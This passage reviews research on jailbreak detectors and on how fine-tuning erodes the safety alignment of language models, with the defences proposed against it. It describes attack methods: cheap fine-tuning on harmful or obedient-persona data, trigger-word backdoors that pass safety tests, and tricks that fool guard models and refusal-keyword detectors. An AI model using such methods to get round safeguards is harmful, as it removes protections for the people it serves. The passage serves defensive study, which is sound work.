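The gradient step matters most on Vicuna, the more weakly aligned model, where it raises the share of attacks refused from 29.6% to 74.3%. These figures include attacks that the detector misses but the model refuses. Vicuna refused 23.3% of the attacks with no defence, so the detector adds about 51 percentage points. LLaMA-Guard did slightly better on this model.

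Gradient Cuff's results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On Vicuna, it stopped every Base64 prompt and 89.2% of GCG prompts, but only 57.0% of TAP prompts and 49.2% of AutoDAN prompts. It detects fluent attacks less reliably than the nonsense strings on which Hu and colleagues first observed the steep slopes. A smaller check on Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B gave average refusal rates of 79% and 99%, but it covered only Base64 and GCG strings made for Vicuna.

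The harmless test prompts were easy cases. Hu and colleagues took them from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and removed everything the site had flagged as toxic. The 100 prompts in the test set included requests for Python code and a funny love poem. A nurse asking about lethal doses would be a harder case. When attacks are rare, even a 3.4% refusal rate can mean that a detector refuses far more harmless prompts than it stops attacks. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts are jailbreaks, a detector with the Vicuna figures would stop about 74 of them and refuse about 3,400 harmless prompts.

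Hu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. Most had little effect on detection, and the largest drop on LLaMA-2 was from 95.0% to 89.8%. On Vicuna, however, an adaptive version of PAIR cut detection from 69.4% to 35.6%. Hu and colleagues describe the overall effect as mild, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of nearly half. The designers of a defence also seldom attack it as hard as others would, so 35.6% should be read as an upper limit on Gradient Cuff's detection rate for attacks of this type.

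### What counts as a refusal

The detector recognises a refusal by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I apologize" and "I cannot". It therefore counts a response that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions as a refusal, and one that declines in other words as compliance. The evaluation uses the same list to score the results, so a mistake in the list can affect both detection and scoring.

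Hu and colleagues checked their keyword-based scores with two AI judges, GPT-4 and LLaMA-Guard. The success rate of attacks on undefended Vicuna was 76.7% by keyword matching, but 46.4% by GPT-4's judgement and 42.5% by LLaMA-Guard's, so many replies that contained no refusal phrase were evidently not harmful either. Gradient Cuff lowered all three rates, to 25.7%, 13.0% and 11.7% respectively. On LLaMA-2, the ranking of defences depends on the judge. GPT-4 judged 2.8% of attacks successful against Gradient Cuff and 1.9% against SmoothLLM, which had performed much worse than Gradient Cuff by keyword matching.

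SmoothLLM garbles some malicious prompts so badly that the answers become harmless. It also garbles innocent prompts, and its low rate of false refusals is misleading because it doesn't count the bad answers that result. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Vicuna scored 30.3% with SmoothLLM and 46.2% with Gradient Cuff.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) confirms that the choice of judge can change conclusions about whether attacks succeed. Judges that first check for a refusal and then separately rate how specific and convincing the answer is agreed better with people. Gradient Cuff could use such a judge because its gradient estimate needs only a yes or no for each response. But every prompt would then need up to 110 judgements as well as up to 110 responses.

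### What it costs to run

Processing the responses in parallel keeps the delay well below 110 times the normal one. Hu and colleagues found that Gradient Cuff raised Vicuna's average time from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds and its memory use from 26 to 42 gigabytes. Prompts rejected at the first step take much less time, but these come mainly from attackers. Ordinary users' prompts pass the first step and so face the full delay.

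The operator also needs access to the embeddings. A company that runs its own model has this access, even if it keeps the weights secret, but a business that rents a model through a text-only interface cannot add Gradient Cuff itself.

### Token Highlighter and Defensive Prompt Patch

*Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) drops the repeated sampling. Many jailbreaks work by getting the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, after which it tends to comply. Token Highlighter measures how likely the model is to begin with "Sure, I'd like to help you with this", and uses back-propagation to find which tokens in the prompt affect that likelihood most. It shrinks the embeddings of the top quarter of tokens, by a factor of 0.3 on Vicuna and 0.5 on LLaMA-2, and the model then answers the altered prompt. The defence adds one forward and one backward pass through the network.

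Token Highlighter weakens a quarter of the tokens in every prompt without classifying the prompt as malicious or harmless, so it depends on harmless requests still being answered properly afterwards. In the examples that Hu and colleagues examined, the highlighted tokens in harmless prompts were mostly question words and punctuation, while in GCG prompts they were all in the added string. IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* offers the method as a way to examine suspicious prompts, where a person can check the highlighted tokens.

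With LLaMA-Guard as the judge, Token Highlighter cut the average success rate of six attacks on Vicuna from 73.0% to 14.2%, while Gradient Cuff cut it to 24.3%. Two of the six attacks differed from those in the earlier paper. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate by at most about ten percentage points, though Hu and colleagues tried only two kinds.

In *Defensive Prompt Patch*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) defend against jailbreaks by appending a fixed sentence to every user's prompt. A genetic search for this sentence starts with a hand-written version, uses a language model to produce variants, and keeps those that score best while swapping in synonyms and recombining parts. The score is a weighted sum of the log-probability of a refusal after a jailbreak and the log-probability of a helpful answer after a harmless request. The search therefore needs the model's probabilities, but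 the finished sentence can be used without them.

The resulting sentences are strange. The one for LLaMA-2 is a polite request for "a thorough response" that doesn't mention safety. The one for Mistral-7B is an instruction to start with "I'm sorry" if the query concerns "defective components". Xiong and colleagues call the patches interpretable because they are fluent English, but reading them doesn't explain why they work. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) replaced "interpretable" with "generalizable" in the title of the version they published at ACL.

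On LLaMA-2, the patch reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 51.5% to 3.8%. The model's win rate, the share of its answers that a judge prefers to a reference model's, rose from 81.4% to 83.0%. That patch was the best of three developed from different starting sentences. The other two had win rates of 74.6% and 70.7%, so a typical patch probably harms the win rate more than the best result suggests. On Mistral, attack success fell from 98.5% to 2.0%, and the win rate fell from 90.3% to 75.1%. Adaptive attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time on LLaMA-2 and 46.9% on Mistral, where the two most successful reached about 84%.

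### Choosing a defence

In the workshop slides *Exploring and Mitigating Safety Risks for Generative AI*, Chen (2025) tells AI providers that no single defence suits everyone. He asks them, "What's your safety budget?", meaning how much usefulness they will give up for safety, and what access and computing time they have.

| Defence | Access needed in use | Extra work per prompt | Attack success without and with the defence |
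|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | Embeddings | Up to 110 sampled responses | Vicuna: 73.0% and 24.3% |
| Token Highlighter | Embeddings and gradients | One pass forwards and backwards | Vicuna: 73.0% and 14.2% |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | Text | A slightly longer prompt | Mistral: 98.5% and 2.0% |

The last row covers a different model and set of attacks, so it doesn't show that the defence that uses the least compute is also the strongest.

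Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter let the operator adjust how much usefulness to trade for safety. When Hu and colleagues loosened Gradient Cuff's threshold on LLaMA-2 until it refused 7.0% of harmless prompts, it stopped 96.8% of attacks. They also combined Token Highlighter with a safety reminder in Vicuna's instructions. Reducing Token Highlighter's multiplier from 0.5 to 0.3 lowered attack success from 36.2% to 2.3% and the win rate from 65.3% to 53.6%. A further cut to 0.2 lowered attack success by less than one percentage point and the win rate by about 21 points.

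### Tests by other researchers

The defences' computing requirements look less favourable in an outside evaluation. *SelfGrader* (2026), which introduces a competing detector, compares them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Across six sets of attacks, the average success rate was 9.98% without a defence, 2.39% with Gradient Cuff and 3.34% with Token Highlighter, the reverse of the order Hu and colleagues found on Vicuna. Gradient Cuff took 39.76 seconds and Token Highlighter 27.78, compared with 0.86 for the undefended model. Token Highlighter also needed about 29 gigabytes of extra memory. A better implementation might reduce these figures, but they don't support Token Highlighter's reputation as the lightweight option.

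Other comparisons depend on how carefully the testers configured competing methods. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested Gradient Cuff with the recommended ten samples and ten directions, but with a fixed threshold of 100. Hu and colleagues set the threshold separately for each model, at 131 and 429. If the scale is the same, a fixed threshold of 100 would refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the result would be poor evidence of how Gradient Cuff performs when used as its designers intended. *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak guardrails, recommends judging them on security, efficiency and usefulness together, which would reveal when a setting improves detection at the expense of more false refusals.

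Llama-3 dates from 2024, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of these three defences on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Newer models may refuse in words that the keyword list doesn't contain. Many of them also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so generating 110 responses would take far more computation.

Chen's group has also worked on the related problem of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model will read. Attention Tracker, by Kuo-Han Hung, Ching-Yun Ko and colleagues including Chen, detects these instructions by tracking the model's attention scores, which measure how much weight it gives to each part of its input.

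For the longer term, Chen argues that "we must use AI to govern AI", with systems that look for risks, reduce them and evaluate the result while people control how much oversight they keep. He calls safety the new arms race among AI companies, but thinks it should be a public good, developed through open research. His recent work follows the first idea. His publication list for 2026 includes Guardian-as-an-Advisor, on models that monitor other models, and a guardrail, trained on synthetic data, for AI agents, both led by Yue Huang. A separate guardian doesn't need access to the protected model's embeddings or repeated samples from it. But it is an AI judge, with the biases Chen describes, and attackers can try to fool it too.

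## How fine-tuning weakens safety alignment and what reduces the damage

Gradient Cuff looks for jailbreaks in the pattern of a model's refusals, but fine-tuning can remove those refusals. In 2023 Meta was encouraging developers to fine-tune Llama-2, and OpenAI had just begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. That year, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and Tinghao Xie led a study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that measured how fine-tuning affected the safety alignment of both models. Chen was one of the four other authors.

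They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
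| 10 implicitly harmful examples | 0%, 87.3% | 0%, 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless, with images) | not run | 0%, 18.8% |

The openly harmful examples pair harmful requests with answers that comply. Fine-tuning on ten of them through OpenAI's service cost under $0.20 and was enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. The same attack took five weight updates on Llama-2. Both models then complied with harmful requests that were not among the training examples.

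The implicitly harmful examples contain nothing toxic, but they train the model to adopt an obedient persona and begin its answers by agreeing. Neither the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried nor their own GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage, but it affects developers who don't know anything has gone wrong. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

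An attacker can get around safety tests run after fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals together with harmful examples that contained a few trigger words. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary benchmark and 63.3% with the trigger words added. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data worked better. Adding 100 of them to 100 harmful examples cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. Stanford HAI (2024) concluded in a policy brief on the study that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

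### Newer models

Open models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 show the same collapse in safety after training on harmful data. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave safe answers to 90.2% of AdvBench's harmful prompts before fine-tuning on harmful examples from Qi's study, and to 3.3% afterward.

Fine-tuning on harmless data has a less consistent effect. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Alpaca. This raised the attack success rate by only about three percentage points, unless they set the learning rate so high that the model became less useful. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on the same data raised the rate to 86.7%. They counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, which exaggerates the harm, but the difference between the models is large.

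*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), which covers Llama and Qwen models, reports that fine-tuning can make a model's answers less coherent, so a harmfulness rate is hard to interpret without checking whether the model still works. None of these tests covers the large commercial models of 2026.

### The safety basin

One explanation for the collapse concerns the shape of the space of possible weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, took an aligned model's weights $\theta$, drew a random direction $d$, and scaled it so that in every layer it was as long as the layer's own weights. They then measured

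$$f(\alpha)=S(\theta+\alpha d),$$

where $S$ is the share of 80 harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse. With $\alpha=0.1$, the change is a tenth as long as the weights themselves.

ShengYun Peng and his colleagues tested four models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families. In all four, $S$ stayed low near the original weights and then jumped almost like a step farther away. They call the flat region a safety basin. General ability instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually.

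Chen and his coauthors fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples. Each pass through the data moved the model's weights further from their starting point, until they left the safety basin, the region around the original weights where the model stays about as safe as it was. Attacks then succeeded 95.4% of the time. When the researchers mixed in 100 safe examples, the weights stayed inside the basin and attacks succeeded about 0.2% of the time.

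Their VISAGE score, which is meant to predict how well a model will withstand fine-tuning, averages the safety margin, $100-S$, over random changes of up to half the length of the weights. Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3, and after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples their attack success rates were 85.2% and 89.2%. The model with the higher score was slightly safer, as predicted, but both failed against most attacks, so the result is weak evidence that the score is a good predictor.

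A deeper problem with random directions is that, in a space with billions of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to the path that fine-tuning takes, as Peng and colleagues note. A basin can therefore be wide in almost every direction and still have an edge very close by in the direction of fine-tuning. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 is added to its weights. Qi's ten-example attack on Llama-2 took five steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. Qi's optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so no weight moved much more than 0.00025, less than a tenth of that noise. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the direction of a weight change affects safety far more than its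 size. Goodfellow made a similar objection to CLEVER, that random samples can miss a narrow steep region.

*AsFT* (2025), which proposes a defence that keeps fine-tuning within the basin, also defines the basin by random directions.

### A theory of the trade-off

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse two ways to protect a model during fine-tuning. One is to mix in safety data, which means minimising

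$$\text{task loss}+\lambda\cdot\text{safety loss},$$

where a loss is low when the model gives the desired answers and $\lambda$ sets how much safety counts. Their bound on the capability that this costs is

$$\lambda\sum_{x}\hat D(x)\,D_{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,|\,\mu_f(x)\big).$$

The sum covers only prompts $x$ that can occur in both datasets. $\hat D(x)$ is how often the prompt occurs in the safety data, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much the answers in the safety data, $\hat\mu$, differ from those in the task data, $\mu_f$. Suppose the safety data trains a model to refuse questions about lethal doses, while a hospital's data trains it to answer them. These prompts add to the bound, and raising $\lambda$ makes the conflict more damaging. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero.

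The other way is to keep the new weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the aligned ones. The safety loss can then rise by at most $L_s\epsilon$, where the local Lipschitz constant $L_s$ is the steepest rate at which the loss changes as the weights move. If the constant were 4 and the distance 0.1, the loss would rise by at most 0.4. Chen and colleagues do not estimate the constant for a real model, so a developer can't use the bound to work out how far it is safe to move the weights.

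The analysis of mixed data assumes that log-probabilities are bounded and that the model can represent the answers it should learn. The analysis of restricted weights assumes that the safety and task losses change smoothly near the aligned model. The assumption that the model can represent these answers is the hardest to accept, because the model must be able to answer the task prompts in one way and all other prompts in another, with no spillover between them. Qi and colleagues found such spillover when training on harmless instructions changed the answers to harmful ones. The theorems also give only upper limits on the losses, so they show what can make the trade-off worse but don't prove that there has to be one.

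Chen and colleagues trained the Llama-2-7B base model on Orca, a set of general instructions that stood in for safety data. Fine-tuning on code, which overlaps least with Orca, reduced capability the least. Keeping the weights close to those of the aligned model limited learning more than mixing in Orca data did. These results fit the theory, but the experiments tested how well a model retains general instructions and included no harmful requests.

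### When the two datasets are alike

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied the overlap between safety data and fine-tuning data, using real refusal data, in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. Companies rarely publish their alignment data, so Lei Hsiung's team aligned their own models from Llama-2 base models, using 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to 7,774 responses to harmful prompts. For each fine-tuning task, they ranked the safety examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to its representations of the task data. They then aligned separate models on the most similar examples, the least similar, and a random selection.

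Models usually stayed safer after fine-tuning if their safety data was dissimilar to the fine-tuning task. With 5,000 safety examples, the 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to summarise chats had a harmfulness rate of 80.3% if the safety data was similar to the task and 70.0% if it was dissimilar. Part of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when the two kinds of model averaged 16.7% and 10.3%.

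On the 7-billion-parameter model, the differences were smaller. After training on Alpaca the rates were 44.7% and 39.7%, and after training on 100 openly harmful examples the order reversed, at 67.0% and 69.7%. The amount of safety data mattered more. With all 7,774 examples, the rate after Alpaca was 32.3%, lower than with any selection of 5,000. Similarity is thus a modest predictor, and a developer who can get more safety data should probably add it before trying to choose the best examples.

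Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a company offering fine-tuning could compare a customer's data with the alignment data of several models, then fine-tune the model whose alignment data is least similar. They also recommend keeping alignment data private so that attackers cannot imitate it.

### Safe LoRA

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weight matrix fixed and trains a small update that is added to it. The update is the product $\Delta W=AB^T$ of two narrow matrices. A layer with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8, the setting Hsu and colleagues used, LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers for it.

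Safe LoRA, developed by Chia-Yi Hsu with Chen and others, corrects this update after training and needs no extra data. It subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's, layer by layer, and treats the difference as the direction of alignment. It then projects each layer's update onto that direction and measures the cosine between the original and the projection, which is 1 if they point the same way. If the cosine is below a threshold, Safe LoRA replaces the update with the projection.

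In two dimensions, if the alignment direction is $(1,0)$ and the update is $(3,4)$, the projection is $(3,0)$. The update has length 5, so the cosine between it and its projection is $3/5=0.6$. With a threshold of 0.7, the update becomes $(3,0)$. With a threshold of 0.5, it stays $(3,4)$.

In a real layer $V$ is a matrix, and the projection is

$$\hat C=V(V^TV)^{-1}V^T,$$

which keeps whatever part of the update lies in the space spanned by all of $V$'s columns. That can be a great many directions. If $V$ is square and invertible, its columns span the whole space and the projection changes nothing.

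By default, Hsu and colleagues use a version that is about 250 times faster to compute,

$$C=\frac{VV^T}{\|V\|_F},$$

where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of $V$'s squared entries. This is not a true projection, because it also rescales. Writing the direction in the example as $(2,0)$ would turn $(3,4)$ into $(6,0)$. For a square layer, the average scaling factor equals the typical size of the change that alignment made to a single weight, which is far below 1. The fast version therefore removes most of a typical update in the layers it alters, including parts that do no harm.

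The results are what one would expect if the correction had simply cancelled the training. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2's average harmfulness score was 4.66 out of 5. When Hsu and colleagues corrected every layer, the score fell to 1.055, compared with 1.058 for the original model. The attack success rate returned to its original 3.03%, and the quality score was 6.34, compared with 6.31 originally.

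In a more informative test, they trained Llama-2 on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, then corrected only seven layers, about 11% of the total. Attack success fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%, still above the original model's 34%. Llama-3-8B needed corrections to about 35% of its layers, and mixing in safety examples worked slightly better for that model.

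Safe LoRA has done less well in later tests. In *Shape it Up!*, Safe LoRA, run with the settings from its released code, hardly helped a model trained only on harmful data. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* found that it made Llama models safer but consistently less capable, and that a Qwen-8B model trained on science questions became less safe and less accurate. Hsu and colleagues themselves warn that attackers who know the method may be able to design attacks that get around it.

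### Selecting data with SEAL

*SEAL* (2024), by Han Shen, Chen, Payel Das and Tianyi Chen, removes risky examples before training. It learns a selector by solving two nested problems, fine-tuning a model on the selected data and adjusting the selection so that the fine-tuned model does well on trusted safe examples. A selector learnt on a small model can be reused for a larger one, which saves computation. In the *Shape it Up!* tests, a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, and SEAL discarded a fifth of the data, enough to have covered every harmful example. The resulting model still answered only 15.8% of AdvBench prompts safely.

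### Reweighting within each response

A simpler filter uses a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, and drops the examples it flags. *Shape it Up!* calls this rejection sampling. It works fairly well unless someone tries to fool the guard model. When the researchers added a misleading sentence to the end of every harmful response, the share that the guard model missed rose from 3% to 34%, and the fine-tuned model's rate of safe answers on AdvBench fell from 79.2% to 14.8%.

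Their own method, STAR-DSS, judges each response piece by piece. After every five tokens the guard reads the response so far, and the STAR score is the probability it gives to "safe" as opposed to "unsafe":

$$s=\sigma(\text{logit}_{\text{safe}}-\text{logit}_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, so a difference of 0 gives 0.5 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The training loss for each token in that piece is

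$$s\cdot L_{CE}+(1-s)\cdot\lambda\cdot L_{KL}.$$

Minimising $L_{CE}$ makes the model imitate the example, and minimising $L_{KL}$ keeps its predictions close to those of the original aligned model. With $\lambda=0.5$, a piece that scores 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9 on imitation and 0.05 on staying close to the original model, while a piece that scores 0.1 gets weights of 0.1 and 0.45. The model can therefore learn mainly from the harmless part of a response.

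These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. HEx-PHI is the benchmark from Qi's study. The mixed data is nine parts mathematics problems, one part harmful examples and one part trusted safe examples. The last column gives accuracy on mathematics.

| Method | Harmful data: safe on HEx-PHI | Harmful data: safe on AdvBench | Mixed data: safe on HEx-PHI | Mixed data: safe on AdvBench | Mixed data: maths |
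|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.9% | 3.3% | 73.9% | 89.5% | 35.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 5.5% | 3.9% | 76.4% | 97.1% | 34.3% |
| SEAL | not run | not run | 13.0% | 15.8% | 34.2% |
| Rejection sampling | 56.4% | 79.2% | 83.3% | 94.2% | 35.6% |
| STAR-DSS | 72.1% | 89.4% | 86.1% | 97.5% | 35.1% |

### Does it "almost solve" the problem?

In July 2025 Chen gave a talk called *There's No Free Lunch in Safety in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. By October he was saying that STAR-DSS "almost solves" the problem. The figures largely support him for a company that runs the training itself. Before fine-tuning, the model gave safe answers to 75.5% of HEx-PHI prompts and 90.2% of AdvBench prompts. When it was trained only on harmful data, STAR-DSS kept it within about three percentage points of both scores, with almost no loss of general accuracy. But the original scores came from a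 small model that already failed on about a quarter of HEx-PHI prompts. With mixed data, rejection sampling, a much simpler method, came close to the same results.

The method also depends on its guard, though less than rejection sampling does. When the harmful responses ended with the misleading sentence, STAR-DSS still produced safe answers to 82.9% of AdvBench prompts. The accompanying theorem limits the fine-tuned model's rate of harmful responses to

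$$\text{original rate}+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}+\delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original's, and $\delta$ is the guard's worst miss rate on any harmful piece of text. If there is even one harmful passage that the guard always misses, $\delta$ is 1 and the limit is empty.

Harmful data that looks safe is also a problem for STAR-DSS. When the STAR score is close to 1, the loss is nearly the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the proof no longer controls $\varepsilon$. Qi's ten implicitly harmful examples passed every moderation tool his team tried. If the guard also rated them safe, STAR-DSS would train on them almost as ordinary fine-tuning does.

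An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't need to fool the guard, because STAR-DSS, SEAL and Safe LoRA are all training steps that the attacker can skip. The table's first row shows this case, in which the model gave safe answers to 3.3% of AdvBench prompts after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data.
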